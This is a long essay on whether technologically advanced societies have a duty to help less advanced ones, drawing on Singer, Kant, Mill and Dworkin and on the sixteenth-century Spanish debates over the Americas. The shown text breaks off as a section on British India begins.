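# Whether a more advanced civilisation has a duty to help less advanced ones

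## The question and the ideas it depends on

Whether a more advanced civilisation has a duty to help less advanced ones is a question in moral and political philosophy. "Advanced" here means having more technology and organised knowledge, and implies nothing about wisdom or moral worth. Spanish theologians argued over the question after the conquest of the Americas, and defenders of British rule in India believed that Britain had such a duty. After the First World War, the League of Nations made a version of this duty the official justification for governing territories taken from the defeated powers. The question now arises when rich governments set their aid budgets, when vaccinators meet villagers who do not want the vaccine, and when South American states decide whether to approach forest peoples who avoid outsiders. Science-fiction writers have explored it through starship crews who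 encounter planets with much less advanced technology. Humanity would be the less advanced party if a civilisation capable of interstellar travel reached Earth.

People who argue about this question often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own defence: that a more advanced society may help a less advanced one, that it must help, and that it may rule the other society in order to help it.

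Not everyone accepts that a more advanced civilisation may help a less advanced one. A strict rule of non-interference forbids an outside society from interfering in another's development, even when it could do some good. The claim that it must help is stronger, because it adds a duty to aid, which is a moral requirement to benefit others in need when one can do so without giving up too much. Some philosophers think helping is permitted but not a duty. Tom Beauchamp's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Bernard Gert, for whom moral rules forbid causing harm, while helping is an ideal that people can fall short of without doing wrong, unless they have a role that requires it, such as a doctor's.

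A duty to help does not by itself give the helper authority over the people being helped. A surgeon who comes upon a road accident may well have a duty to stop, but does not thereby gain a say in how the injured driver runs the family business. Getting from a duty to help to a right to rule requires a further premise, usually that the people in question cannot secure their own good and that only government by outsiders will secure it for them. Defenders of the civilising mission, the claim that colonial rule was right because it improved the people under it, asserted this premise. One can therefore hold that the duty to help is very strong and still reject colonial rule, whatever one's account of why such rule is wrong.

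### Singer's rescue argument

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gave the best-known argument that the rich must help. Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
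2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering at such a price, by paying for relief.

It follows that they ought to pay. The argument depends most on the second premise, which Singer supports with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy their clothes, which matters very little compared with a child's death, and almost everyone agrees that the passer-by ought to wade in. The principle behind that judgement applies at any distance, so a stranger ten thousand miles away counts as much as a neighbour's child. It also applies however many other people could help, so if a crowd stands around the pond doing nothing, each person in it still ought to go in.

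Singer gives a strong and a weak version of the principle. The strong version requires people to keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something as important as what it prevents, and Singer accepts that this could leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. The weak version lets them stop as soon as they would have to give up anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version, but offers the weak one to show that even it would change rich people's lives a good deal, since most people don't think new clothes bought for fashion are morally significant. In a later postscript, Singer conceded to a critic, John Arthur, that someone could sincerely think fashionable clothes do matter, which makes the weak version too easy to escape. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Singer kept the principle but worried that so high a standard might put people off altogether, and proposed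 a sliding scale starting at one per cent of income as the public standard.

The argument concerns individuals but extends easily to states. In 1971 Singer compared the £14.75 million Britain had given for the refugees with the more than £275 million it had already spent on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Singer (1993) said explicitly that the conclusion applies to governments as well as to each well-off person. When the passer-by is a society, more advanced technology widens the range of things it can prevent and lowers the cost of preventing them. Nobody can blame a society without vaccines for failing to vaccinate its neighbours, but one that makes them for pennies has no such excuse. *Poverty is No Pond* (Wenar, 2010) opens with US President Harry Truman reasoning this way in 1949, when he announced that humanity had, for the first time, "the knowledge and skill" to relieve the suffering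 of the world's poor.

The pond is a poor model of relations between societies in some respects, though. A people may have a considered view about being helped, which a small child in the water does not. The rescue is also over once the child is on the bank, but Wenar notes that a child who takes a drug for intestinal worms will very likely have them again within a few months unless somebody stays to deal with the source. The rescuer harms nobody, while Wenar argues that outside aid, even when it does good on balance, will probably leave some people worse off by strengthening a corrupt official or ruining a local producer. He objects that Singer's principle draws attention only to what the helper gives up.

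That last complaint is slightly unfair to Singer's 1972 paper. The paper defines "without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" to include not causing anything else comparably bad and not doing anything wrong in itself, so harm to third parties counts. Wenar's facts are a stronger objection to the third premise, because a distant giver often cannot tell whether that condition is met.

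Singer's gloss also matters for the claim about ruling, because anyone who thinks that governing a people against its will is a serious wrong can count it among the sacrifices that stop the principle from applying. The BBVA OpenMind essay allows for this by naming violations of rights and injustice. So the rescue argument alone does not justify empire. How strong an objection this is depends on the reader's other moral views. A strict utilitarian, who cares only about total welfare, would have to ask each time whether foreign rule did more harm than good.

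Help with conditions falls between helping a society and ruling it. In the postscript, Singer thought there was a serious case for refusing aid to countries that take no steps to slow their population growth, on the ground that such aid only postpones famine. Singer answered the objection that this would coerce a sovereign nation by saying that nobody forces a country to accept aid, and that no one has an obligation to give aid that will not work. This reply holds only if the forecast that aid will fail is right, and the donor makes that forecast. In the later BBVA OpenMind essay, Singer stressed that parents have fewer children when more of them survive, which makes cutting off aid to a fast-growing country look much worse.

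### Kant's looser duty

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, also thought that everyone has a duty to help others, but he understood that duty differently. Marcia Baron and Melissa Seymour Fahmy explain in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that for Kant it is first a duty to make other people's happiness one's aim and to live accordingly. Kant calls the duty "wide" because it leaves each person to judge whom to help, how, and to some extent how much. A person may do far more for their parents than for strangers, for example. Baron and Fahmy doubt that Kant requires anyone to do as much as possible, but they add that people who help only when it is easy, or when they benefit from it, have not really adopted the aim.

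Kant and Singer agree that someone who can easily save a child drowning in a pond must do so. Thomas Hill, who defends Kant's view in *Duties and Choices in Philanthropic Giving*, finds in Kant a stricter duty to help people in distress when one easily can, in addition to the general duty to help others. Kant and Singer disagree about what is required beyond easy rescues. A rich state that follows Singer has to keep asking whether its next million would do more good abroad. A state that follows Kant can choose which causes to support and can favour its neighbours, as long as it still treats the needs of outsiders as its concern.

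Kant is stricter than Singer about the manner of helping. He says that one can benefit other adults only according to their own idea of happiness, and not by "forcing a gift" on them, with exceptions for young children and the insane. He also denies that anyone has a duty to perfect other people, because a person's perfection consists in setting ends by their own understanding of duty, and no one can do that for someone else. If he is right, the civilising mission was confused from the start, since it assumed that outsiders could improve other adults. Helpers may still refuse to supply things that others want but have no right to.

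Kant also thought that most people who can afford to be generous can do so because unjust government has favoured them, and that their gifts may then not deserve to be called beneficence. If the same applies to societies, what a rich country calls aid may be closer to repayment. The philosopher Thomas Pogge later developed this idea for the world economy.

### Paternalism and the harm principle

Kant's remark about forced gifts describes what philosophers call paternalism. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, says that X acts paternalistically towards Y when three conditions hold:

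1. X does something, or omits to do something, that interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does so without Y's consent.
3. X does so only because X believes it will make Y better off or otherwise serve Y's good.

A medical team that treats a village at the village's request does not meet the first two conditions, so it is not acting paternalistically, however much more it knows than the villagers. An army that seizes a gold mine does not meet the third, so the seizure is robbery rather than paternalism, and the main objection to it is a different one.

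Colonial governments are harder to classify as paternalistic, since they usually had several motives and emphasised the kindest in public. Taken literally, Dworkin's "only" would mean that a government that also wanted revenue was never paternalistic. Kalle Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, shows that philosophers disagree about whether benevolence must be the only reason for the interference, the main reason or just one of the reasons. Grill suggests looking at each reason that people had or gave for the interference, instead of asking whether the act as a whole is paternalistic. This suits the historical material because one can then ask whether "it was for their good" would have justified a policy, separately from whether anyone in the colonial office believed it.

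Dworkin's definition of paternalism also covers omissions, and he counts withholding information that people have a right to as a clear case of interference. An advanced society that hides the existence of a cure from a less advanced one to protect the latter's way of life may therefore be acting paternalistically, even if it believes it is leaving that society alone.

The standard case against paternalism comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, the only good reason to use power over a member of a "civilized community" against that person's will is to prevent harm to others. The person's own good can justify arguing, persuading or pleading, but not compulsion. Mill exempted societies that he considered backward, an exception bound up with his defence of British rule in India. He also calls it a great misunderstanding to think the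 principle tells people to leave each other to their fates, and he asks for far more unselfish effort on behalf of others.

The principle's strength depends on the argument for it. In *Paternalism*, an earlier paper with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first, based on consequences, is that adults generally manage their own lives better than others would manage them. Dworkin points out that this gives only a presumption against interference, since there could be exceptions. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when one chooses badly. This argument still allows some paternalism, such as refusing to let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end their freedom to choose.

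Mill's example of an exception is a man about to step on to a damaged bridge, who speaks only Japanese and whom nobody present can warn. Soft paternalism allows others to hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and requires them to let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Hard paternalism allows people to stop him even then, at least sometimes. Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A "weak" paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience, and a "strong" one would overrule a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to safety.

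Meetings between societies with very different knowledge closely resemble the bridge case. A people with no experience of a disease cannot know what it is refusing when it refuses protection from it, and the two sides may not share a language. This makes soft paternalism attractive, and in a real emergency it may be right. But it is justified only until the weaker party understands the facts, and the stronger party usually decides when that has happened. The stronger party can therefore keep treating every refusal as proof that the other side does not yet understand. Trusteeship, rule over a people for their own benefit until they can govern themselves, has the same weakness if the trustee also judges when they are ready.

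### When the person overruled is a people

Mill and Dworkin write mostly about individuals, but the members of a society do not all want the same thing. Grill's chapter is about actions that affect many people at once, and its main result is that the same act can be paternalistic towards some of them and not towards others. For example, most chainsaw buyers are glad of safety rules, and the libertarian who wants the dangerous model is the only one the state is overruling for their own good.

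Several philosophers have tried to settle such cases by majority consent. On what Grill calls the willing majority view, a measure that restricts and benefits everyone is not paternalistic if most people consent and the aim is to benefit that majority, though it may be unfair to the rest. Fluoride in drinking water is the usual example. Grill doubts that this works, because half is an arbitrary threshold and a majority with almost nothing at stake could outvote a minority whose lives the measure would transform. Some of the majority may also consent because they think the minority needs saving from itself, in which case their support is itself paternalistic.

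An outside society must first decide whose consent to seek. Wenar observes that when aid agencies work with village elders, who are often the most conservative people in the village, the elders gain power. Asking the young or the women instead would shift power towards them. Self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status and way of life, seems to solve this problem by letting the people itself choose. But any appeal to it has to assume something like the idea that a group can be a victim of paternalism in its own right, apart from its members, a question Grill deliberately leaves aside.

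Even with that assumption, a hard case remains. Suppose that a people's recognised leaders refuse an outside medicine, but one mother wants it for her sick child, who, like the child in the pond, has no say. Outsiders must either override the leaders or leave the child without the medicine. Mill's principle favours the mother, since it protects individuals against their own societies as well as against strangers, while self-determination favours the leaders.

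Paternalism may be less demeaning when it comes from a distance. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024), an article in the journal *Law and Philosophy*, argues that a state's general rules demean people less than one person's meddling in another's life, though policy-makers may still look down on those they regulate. That argument concerns a state and its own citizens. Foreign rulers are also distant from the people they govern, but those people generally have no vote to use against rulers who look down on them.

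### What "advanced" does and does not mean

None of these arguments implies that the more advanced society has a higher moral standing. Kant argues at the opening of the *Groundwork*, reprinted as *From Kant's Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, that intelligence, power and riches are good only with a good will behind them, and can otherwise become "extremely bad and mischievous". Technology increases what a society can do, including the harm it can do. Singer, in the BBVA OpenMind essay, judges the industrialised nations' failure to cut their greenhouse gas emissions a greater wrong than those the imperial powers committed. Whether or not that ranking is right, only technologically advanced societies could have committed that wrong.

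Superior knowledge gives some authority about the means to ends that both sides share, such as keeping children alive. Someone who knows how cholera spreads, for example, has better grounds for an opinion about wells than someone who does not. This authority does not extend to how people should marry, worship or divide their land. A technologically advanced society may also be morally better in some respect, but showing this takes evidence other than its technology.

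The label "less advanced" is disputed. In the address that Wenar quotes, Truman called the economic life of the world's poor "primitive and stagnant", which suggests a single path of development with some people further along it. But a society can be ahead in some kinds of knowledge and behind in others. A forest people with no metal tools may know hundreds of plants that no visiting botanist could name. People who rank societies also tend to put their own at the top, and rulers have used such rankings to justify their rule. According to Wenar, some radical critics hold that most people in severe poverty do not want others to "develop" them out of it. "More advanced" and "less advanced" can still describe a real difference in technology and organised knowledge, as long as they are not taken to imply a single path or a moral ranking.

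### Four objections

Four objections come up again and again, some against the duty to help and some only against ruling in its name.

Outsiders may not understand a society well enough to predict how their help will affect it, and this problem is likely to be worse the more the two societies differ. Wenar finds that aid agencies seldom measure the wider effects of their projects.

The question also depends on the recipient's right to choose. A person may refuse a benefit for reasons that outsiders think are mistaken, or without giving a reason, and a people may claim the same right collectively. On this view, help can wrong those who receive it even when it works.

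The question also involves the helper's self-interest and power. Wenar reports that most experts agree donors have given much aid for strategic reasons rather than to reduce poverty. A party strong enough to rescue another is usually also strong enough to exploit it, and the weaker party may have no way to hold the stronger one to account.

The last objection is that efforts described as help have done harm in the past. *More Than Charity* (2002), a critique of Singer in *Ethics & International Affairs*, starts from the observation that the history of poverty relief "is littered with serious failures". Colonial governments also described much of what they did as help. Anyone who now proposes to help a less advanced society has to explain why this attempt would turn out differently.

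## Spain and the peoples of the Americas, 1511 to 1551

In the decades after Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, Spanish friars, scholars and officials argued over what Spain owed the peoples of the Americas and whether it could rule them for their own good. Pope Alexander VI had granted the Spanish monarchs authority over the new lands in 1493 and charged them with converting the inhabitants, whom Spaniards called Indians. Catholics of the time considered conversion the greatest help one person could give another, because they believed that people who died without the faith could not be saved. Defenders of the conquest also promised benefits that did not depend on this belief, including better government and an end to human sacrifice.

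### The encomienda and Montesinos's sermon

The encomienda gave a colonist the labour or tribute of a group of Indians, and in return the colonist promised to protect them and have them taught the Catholic faith. Queen Isabella authorised the practice on Hispaniola in 1503, contrary to an earlier instruction, because the colonists could not otherwise support themselves. In 1509 King Ferdinand set the grants at eighty Indians for some colonists and a hundred for others, and limited them to between one and three years.

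Officially, this was help in exchange for work, though the Indians had not asked for the help and had no say in the terms. In practice, colonists forced them to work in fields and mines, according to *Thoughts on Bartolomé de Las Casas OP*. Glen Carman, who studies the period's theories of just war, adds that the system often deprived them of their basic freedoms and control of their land. The arrangement encouraged this because the colonist who owed the Indians care also profited from working them harder, and the king who could have enforced the promise was across the ocean.

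On the fourth Sunday of Advent in 1511, the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos preached against the colonial leaders in his congregation. *A Prophetic Challenge to the Church* quotes a version of the sermon in which he told them that they were in mortal sin for their cruelty and asked "by what right or justice" they kept the Indians in servitude. This version comes from a history by Bartolomé de las Casas, a priest who was probably there, according to the Hispanic theological association AETH. Las Casas wrote it down years later, so some of the phrasing may be his own.

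Las Casas himself held Indians in encomienda at the time. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he read in Ecclesiasticus that an offering from unjust gains is a mockery. He gave up his encomienda, later joined the Dominicans, and campaigned for the Indians until he died in 1566.

The Crown responded with the Laws of Burgos (1512), which tried to regulate dealings between colonists and Indians, and the New Laws (1542), which declared the Indians free and banned their enslavement, as Columbia College's *The New World* recounts. Pope Paul III had already called them "truly men" and forbidden their enslavement in 1537. But none of these measures established that the Crown had a right to rule the Indians, and theologians now began to question that right.

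### Vitoria on who may rule

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who taught theology at Salamanca, wrote his lecture on the Indians for the academic year 1537–8 and gave it in January 1539, according to the edition *On the American Indians*. In *The First Relectio*, an older English translation, he explains that the subject was open to doubt because, although well-informed and upright men had run the whole business, he kept hearing of massacres, plunder and princes driven out of their possessions.

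Vitoria began by asking whether the Indians had truly owned their lands, and had true rulers, before the Spaniards came. He reasoned that if they had not, it could only be because they were sinners, unbelievers or people without reason. He argued that sin and unbelief do not cancel ownership, and that the Indians were of sound mind. He concluded that they were full owners, and that Spain needed a "title", or legal ground, to rule them.

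Vitoria rejected the legal claims to the Americas that Spaniards relied on most. He argued that neither the emperor nor the Pope is lord of the world, so neither could give the Americas away. Discovery confers ownership only of things that belong to nobody. The peoples of the Americas already owned their lands, so discovery gave the Spaniards no more right to them "than if it had been they who had discovered us". He also argued that Christians could not make war on people for refusing the faith, since natural reason cannot prove it to them.

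He then set out titles that could be valid. Spaniards could travel, trade and preach peacefully, and could use force if the Indians used force to stop them. They could protect converts from persecution, and the Pope could give a largely converted people a Christian ruler. A majority of Indians could freely choose the Spanish king as their ruler, and an Indian people fighting a just war could ask for Spanish help, as the Tlaxcalans had done against the Mexicans.

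Vitoria limited these permissions. The Indians had good reason to fear armed strangers, he said, and if they attacked out of fear, the Spaniards could defend themselves but could not seize goods or cities. He also warned against looking for "imaginary causes of war". The right to travel and trade favoured the Spaniards more than it appears to, because only they had ocean-going ships.

The title most relevant to the duty to help is the rescue of innocent people from tyranny or human sacrifice. Vitoria argued that God has charged everyone with the care of their neighbours, and that the Indians are neighbours, so anyone may defend them from an unjust death, and princes especially should. In his view, the Spaniards need not wait until a victim is being led to sacrifice. They may compel a people to give up the custom and, if nothing else works, replace its rulers. They may do so even if all the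 Indians approve of the custom, because people have no right to hand over themselves or their children to death.

That last step is an answer to the case of the mother whose leaders refuse a medicine for her sick child. Vitoria sides with the individual against the collective, as Mill did later. But within a few lines he moves from a duty to protect victims to a right to replace a government, and he sets no time at which the new rulers must leave. His only limit is that other means must have failed, and the Spaniards would decide whether they had.

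Vitoria put forward one more possible ground for Spanish rule, but wrote, "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it." Some people held that the Indians, though not wholly without reason, could not run a proper state because they lacked adequate laws, magistrates, letters and crafts. If so, Vitoria said, the Spanish monarchs might govern them, "so long as this was clearly for their benefit". He compared the case to a country in which every adult had died and only children remained. If all the Indians really lacked intelligence, he said, the monarchs would even have a duty to take charge.

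This is an early version of trusteeship and of Mill's later argument for British rule in India. It assumes that the Indians cannot govern themselves, but Vitoria himself had found them to be of sound mind, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. The condition that the rule must benefit them is a real limit, but it leaves open who judges whether it does, and in 1539 no Indian could have brought that question before a court that bound the king of Spain.

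### The debate at Valladolid

The most forceful defender of the conquest was Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a priest and scholar with links to the royal court who had translated Aristotle's *Politics*. In about 1545 he wrote a dialogue, *On the Just Causes for War against the Indians*, in which the philosopher Democrates removes a friend's doubts about the wars. Las Casas, by then a bishop in Mexico, returned to Spain to oppose such views and got the Crown to stop the book's publication. Sepúlveda denounced a manual that Las Casas had written for confessors, and the authorities seized it.

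History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People* recounts that in April 1550 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, halted further conquests and summoned a panel of theologians and officials to Valladolid. The theologian Domingo de Soto summarised the question as whether the king could lawfully make war on the Indians before anyone had preached to them, so that they would be easier to teach once subdued.

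Sepúlveda and Las Casas spoke separately rather than face to face. Sepúlveda went first, and Las Casas then read aloud from a manuscript for five or six days. Working from Soto's summary, Sepúlveda wrote answers to twelve of Las Casas's objections. Las Casas wrote twelve much longer replies in time for a second session in April 1551. Las Casas published the papers in 1552, and *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation* (Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes, 2023) translates them into English.

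In *Naturaleza y cultura en la determinación del derecho*, Alvira and Cruz Prados list four main reasons Sepúlveda gave for conquest. He held that the Indians were slaves by nature, that they had sinned against natural law (the moral law that reason can discover without revelation), that the Pope had authorised Spanish rule, and that innocent people among them needed defending.

The argument from natural slavery came from Aristotle. Sepúlveda maintained that more prudent people should rule less prudent ones, that this is good for both, and that the superior may impose it by force if the inferior refuse. He judged the Indians "as inferior to the Spanish as children to adults". Las Casas mostly did not dispute Aristotle's theory but denied that it applied to the Indians. He distinguished several kinds of barbarian, only one of which lives like wild beasts, and argued that the Indians easily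 met Aristotle's own conditions for a good human life.

Sepúlveda knew that the Mexicans had cities, trade and elected kings, but he argued that these proved only that they were not bears or monkeys, and that their willing obedience to their kings showed a servile nature. It is hard to see what the Mexicans could have done to refute him, because if they had resisted their kings, he could have cited disorder instead. Las Casas was right to ask for a fixed standard, even one of Aristotle's, and to compare the evidence with it.

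Las Casas replied that only someone with jurisdiction may punish sins against natural law, such as idolatry and human sacrifice. He cited Saint Paul, who had asked what business he had judging outsiders. Sepúlveda answered, in a text Las Casas printed in *Controversia Las Casas-Sepúlveda*, that Paul had meant only that the Church of his day lacked the worldly power to correct them. On this reading, Christians gained the right to correct other peoples by becoming strong enough to do it. That is a poor rule for relations between unequal societies because it does not restrain the stronger one.

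Sepúlveda and Las Casas both accepted the papal grant, unlike Vitoria, but they disagreed about how to carry it out. Sepúlveda did not want forced baptism, but he thought missionaries could not work safely without soldiers: "how are they to be sent if these barbarians are not conquered first?" Las Casas pointed out that Pope Alexander had described the inhabitants as living peacefully and had told the monarchs to send learned, God-fearing men to teach them. Las Casas thought Spain's sovereignty would take effect only once the people had converted. He added that nobody has a duty to believe a preacher who arrives with robbers and killers.

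Sepúlveda said he wanted to subdue the Indians, not destroy them. Las Casas asked whether anyone could wage war without killing and, if not, exactly how many deaths Sepúlveda would allow.

The defence of the innocent was the hardest of the four reasons to answer, and Las Casas did not reject it outright. He agreed that someone should protect the victims of sacrifice, but said this was the Church's task, not every prince's. He argued that it was better to overlook the practice than to stop it by war, because the people who practised sacrifice had made an understandable mistake and a war would kill more people than it saved.

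### Whether the error was reasonable

Las Casas's defence of the Indians' reasoning was startling enough that Soto, in Carman's view, seems to have been reluctant to report it in full. As First Things' *In Defense of Human Sacrifice* sets it out, the argument has three steps:

1. By natural law, people should honour God and offer God the best they have.
2. Nothing in nature is more valuable than a human life.
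3. People who have only natural reason to guide them may therefore conclude that they should sacrifice human beings.

Las Casas still thought the conclusion false, but he called it a "probable" error, meaning one that those whom a people regards as wisest believe and act on. He said the Romans, the Gauls and the early inhabitants of Spain had made the same mistake. Carman notes that modern historians think Las Casas's classical sources exaggerated how common the practice was, though some ancient peoples did engage in it.

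Las Casas concluded that the Indians had no reason to give up their religion the first few times strangers told them it was wicked, and that no human court could justly punish them in the meantime. He even held that they had a duty to defend their gods, since a mistaken conscience binds a person as a correct one does. Sepúlveda objected that they would then commit no sin by worshipping idols. Las Casas replied that a person can have a duty to follow a false belief and still do wrong by acting on it.

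Sepúlveda and Las Casas also disagreed about the story in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son and then stops him. Sepúlveda took the ending as proof that God rejects human sacrifice. Las Casas replied that God had spared the boy out of mercy, which implies that God could have claimed him. Vitoria had earlier read the story as Sepúlveda did.

Las Casas's argument works well against punishment but does little against rescue. People who have had no chance to know better deserve less blame, and soldiers are bad teachers of a new morality. But Vitoria's title rests on the victim's claim to protection, which is the same whether the priest is wicked or sincerely mistaken. Las Casas also defined a reasonable opinion as one that the leading people of a society approve, and the people about to die may have had no part in forming it.

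The argument does affect how the victims should be rescued. If the priests are honestly mistaken, persuasion has some chance of success, and killing them is harder to justify than killing people who know they are doing wrong. Las Casas claimed that preaching alone could easily end human sacrifice. He offered little evidence that it would be easy, and many contemporaries doubted that peaceful missions would work.

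His standard might also excuse Spanish soldiers, an awkward consequence that he did not draw. Vitoria had taught that in doubtful matters a person who follows the ruling of the wise acts with a safe conscience, even if the ruling is wrong. A soldier who had consulted a theologian who agreed with Sepúlveda might then also claim a reasonable error.

### Whether a war of rescue saves lives

Sepúlveda also claimed that the Mexicans had sacrificed more than 20,000 people a year, so thirty years of Spanish rule had saved 600,000. Las Casas answered that they had sacrificed fewer than fifty a year, because the country could not otherwise have been so populous. He estimated that twenty million people had died under the Spaniards.

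Both men's figures for sacrifice were unreliable. Carman notes that scholars now tend to agree that Mesoamerican peoples practised it on a large scale, but avoid giving even rough totals. Fifty a year is therefore much too low. Las Casas's reasoning was also faulty, because a population of 25 million, one modern estimate for Mexico before the conquest, could lose 20,000 people a year, fewer than one in a thousand, without visibly shrinking.

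In an outline of his *Apologia*, the long text from which he read at Valladolid, Las Casas adds that killing the innocent is strictly forbidden in any case. On this view a rescuer may not kill some innocent people to save others, even if this would save more lives than it took. He allows one exception, for an army that must storm a fortress to win a just war. If children inside die, their deaths are accidental and excusable. But if the attack is unnecessary and the attackers know that there are almost certainly innocents inside, the killing counts as deliberate.

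He thought the Indies failed this test because most Indians, including children, women and labourers, neither performed sacrifices nor approved of them, and a war would fall on them too. This is a strong argument against war, but it also weakens the case against peaceful help. If many Indians disapproved of the custom, stopping it without violence would not have been paternalistic towards them or wronged them, and some might have welcomed the help.

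Sepúlveda accepted a principle that weakened his own case for conquest. In his dialogue, a friend asks Democrates whether the wisest person should always be king, even if that means displacing the lawful heir. Democrates replies that a doctor would rather leave a patient in poor health than attempt a cure that would throw the whole body into greater disorder. By the same reasoning, a ruler should not attempt a conquest that would cause greater disorder than it cures. Sepúlveda could answer only that the cruelties were the sins of particular captains, and that approving of a prince's rule does not mean approving of everything his officers do.

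Alvira and Cruz Prados consider the treatment of abuses the centre of the disagreement between Sepúlveda and Las Casas. Sepúlveda asked whether the war was just in itself and thought better administration could deal with the abuses, while Las Casas held that the institution naturally produced them. They find Sepúlveda more coherent in theory and Las Casas the better judge of human weakness. That seems too generous to Sepúlveda's theory. By 1550 Spaniards had seen for half a century what armed "help" did when nobody could restrain the helpers, and a theory that ignores this leaves out one of the facts on which the justice of a war depends.

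Las Casas argued that Sepúlveda should keep quiet even if he was right, because violent men would use his doctrine as an excuse. This is an unattractive rule for scholars, but anyone who announces a right to intervene does have to consider that some of those who invoke it will be people they would never have trusted with it.

### The collapse of the population

Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492, and estimates differ widely, so regional figures are more useful. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) reports that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, and that the epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million in the highlands. The combined toll is 12 to 25 million deaths.

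Medical reviews give broadly similar accounts but differ on the figures. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* puts the smallpox deaths at between a fifth and a third of a population of 25 million within six months. *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes* reports a much steeper decline in Mexico, to a third of its former population by 1531, and a fall in the Inca empire from about 10 million people in 1532 to 1 million in 1791.

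Most researchers attribute the largest share of the deaths to disease, but they don't agree on a percentage. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, say that the population collapsed primarily because of new infections, to which people had little immunity. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (2022) describes a rival view in which disease was one cause among several, alongside war, killings, falling birth rates, poor sanitation and the breakdown of infrastructure. The two views are partly compatible, since hungry, overworked and displaced people are more likely to die of an infection.

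Acuna-Soto and colleagues argue that the later Mexican epidemics were probably native haemorrhagic fevers, carried by rodents and made worse by extreme drought, rather than diseases from Europe. If so, many of the deaths would not be a direct result of contact and could have happened without the conquest. They would still count against Spain's claim to be a good guardian if its rulers made the population more vulnerable.

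The smallpox of 1519 and 1520 changes the argument about rescuing people from sacrifice. If Sepúlveda was right that 20,000 people were sacrificed each year, the disease killed as many as 250 to 400 years of sacrifice would have. A military expedition from Cuba brought it to the Mexican mainland, but a ship full of unarmed friars could have done the same. Las Casas's peaceful preaching carried the same danger, and to that extent the population collapse is an argument against any close contact, however kind.

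### Deaths that nobody intended

A defender of the duty to help can reply that the Spaniards did not intend the epidemics, since they wanted living workers and converts, and nobody in 1519 understood infection. This is a good answer to the charge of mass murder by disease, but it does not settle how much the deaths count in deciding whether a more advanced society should approach a less advanced one.

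People are not to blame for harm they could not have foreseen, so the first Spaniards to carry smallpox to the Americas did no wrong in that respect. But the lack of blame does not make the deaths any less bad, and anyone deciding what to do next has to count foreseeable deaths like any others. Singer's rescue principle requires the same.

The harm that Spaniards could foresee also changed as the century went on. Smallpox had appeared on Hispaniola by 1507. An outbreak in 1517 killed about a third of the island's native people, and in the next two years the disease reached Cuba and Puerto Rico, where it killed half of the native population. By 1520 a Spanish official could have noticed, even without a theory of germs, that Indians died in great numbers wherever Spaniards settled. Las Casas did not apply his test for the fortress to disease, but it can be applied there too, and it would excuse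 further expeditions only if they were necessary.

How the epidemics affect the duty to help depends on what the helper can do about them. If contact will probably kill a third of a people and the helper cannot prevent it, the case for staying away is strong, even if some of them go on suffering from things the helper could cure. The case is weaker if the helper has vaccines and doctors and can stay long enough to use them, although epidemics have continued to follow contact with Amazonian peoples in modern times. Colonists who had already arrived had a more demanding duty, because they could at least have stopped the forced labour and fed the sick. The encomienda also required them to protect the people they were working to exhaustion.

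### What changed in law and practice

The panel at Valladolid never endorsed Sepúlveda's case, and his dialogue remained unpublished. Historians otherwise disagree about the result, and at least one, Manuel Giménez Fernández, has argued that Las Casas won. The pause in conquests did not last, and Spain later fought wars of expansion in the Americas and the Philippines.

The law changed more than practice did. Alvira and Cruz Prados trace a gradual shift, with setbacks, from armed conquest towards peaceful expansion, ending in the royal Ordinances of 1573. They credit this to decades of meetings, lectures and books as well as to the Valladolid debate. That seems right, since the New Laws came eight years before the debate and the Ordinances more than twenty years after it. They also think official policy combined the two sides' positions by accepting Spain's right to be in the Americas while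 restricting what Spaniards could do there.

Such restrictions worked only as well as the Crown could enforce them. An online edition of Vitoria's *De Indis* says his arguments had little effect because of the distance from Madrid, slow communications and the monarchy's need for colonial wealth. Better ships and faster messages could have reduced the first two problems. But the need for wealth gave the Crown a reason not to enforce its own laws, and the Indians could not compel it to.

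## British rule in India and Mill's defence of it

Vitoria would neither affirm nor condemn the argument that a more capable people may govern a less capable one for its own good. Three centuries later Mill affirmed it, with British India in mind, on condition that the rule improved the people under it. Unlike most defences of empire, his could be refuted by evidence. Historians and economists have gathered a good deal of it, though nobody can observe how India would have fared without British rule.

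### Power as a trust

The East India Company, a London trading corporation, began acquiring territory in India in 1757, and by the 1780s many people in Britain thought its officials were plundering India. In December 1783 the House of Commons debated a bill to put the Company under commissioners named by Parliament. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had helped draft the bill, argued in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783* that the Company had forfeited its right to govern.

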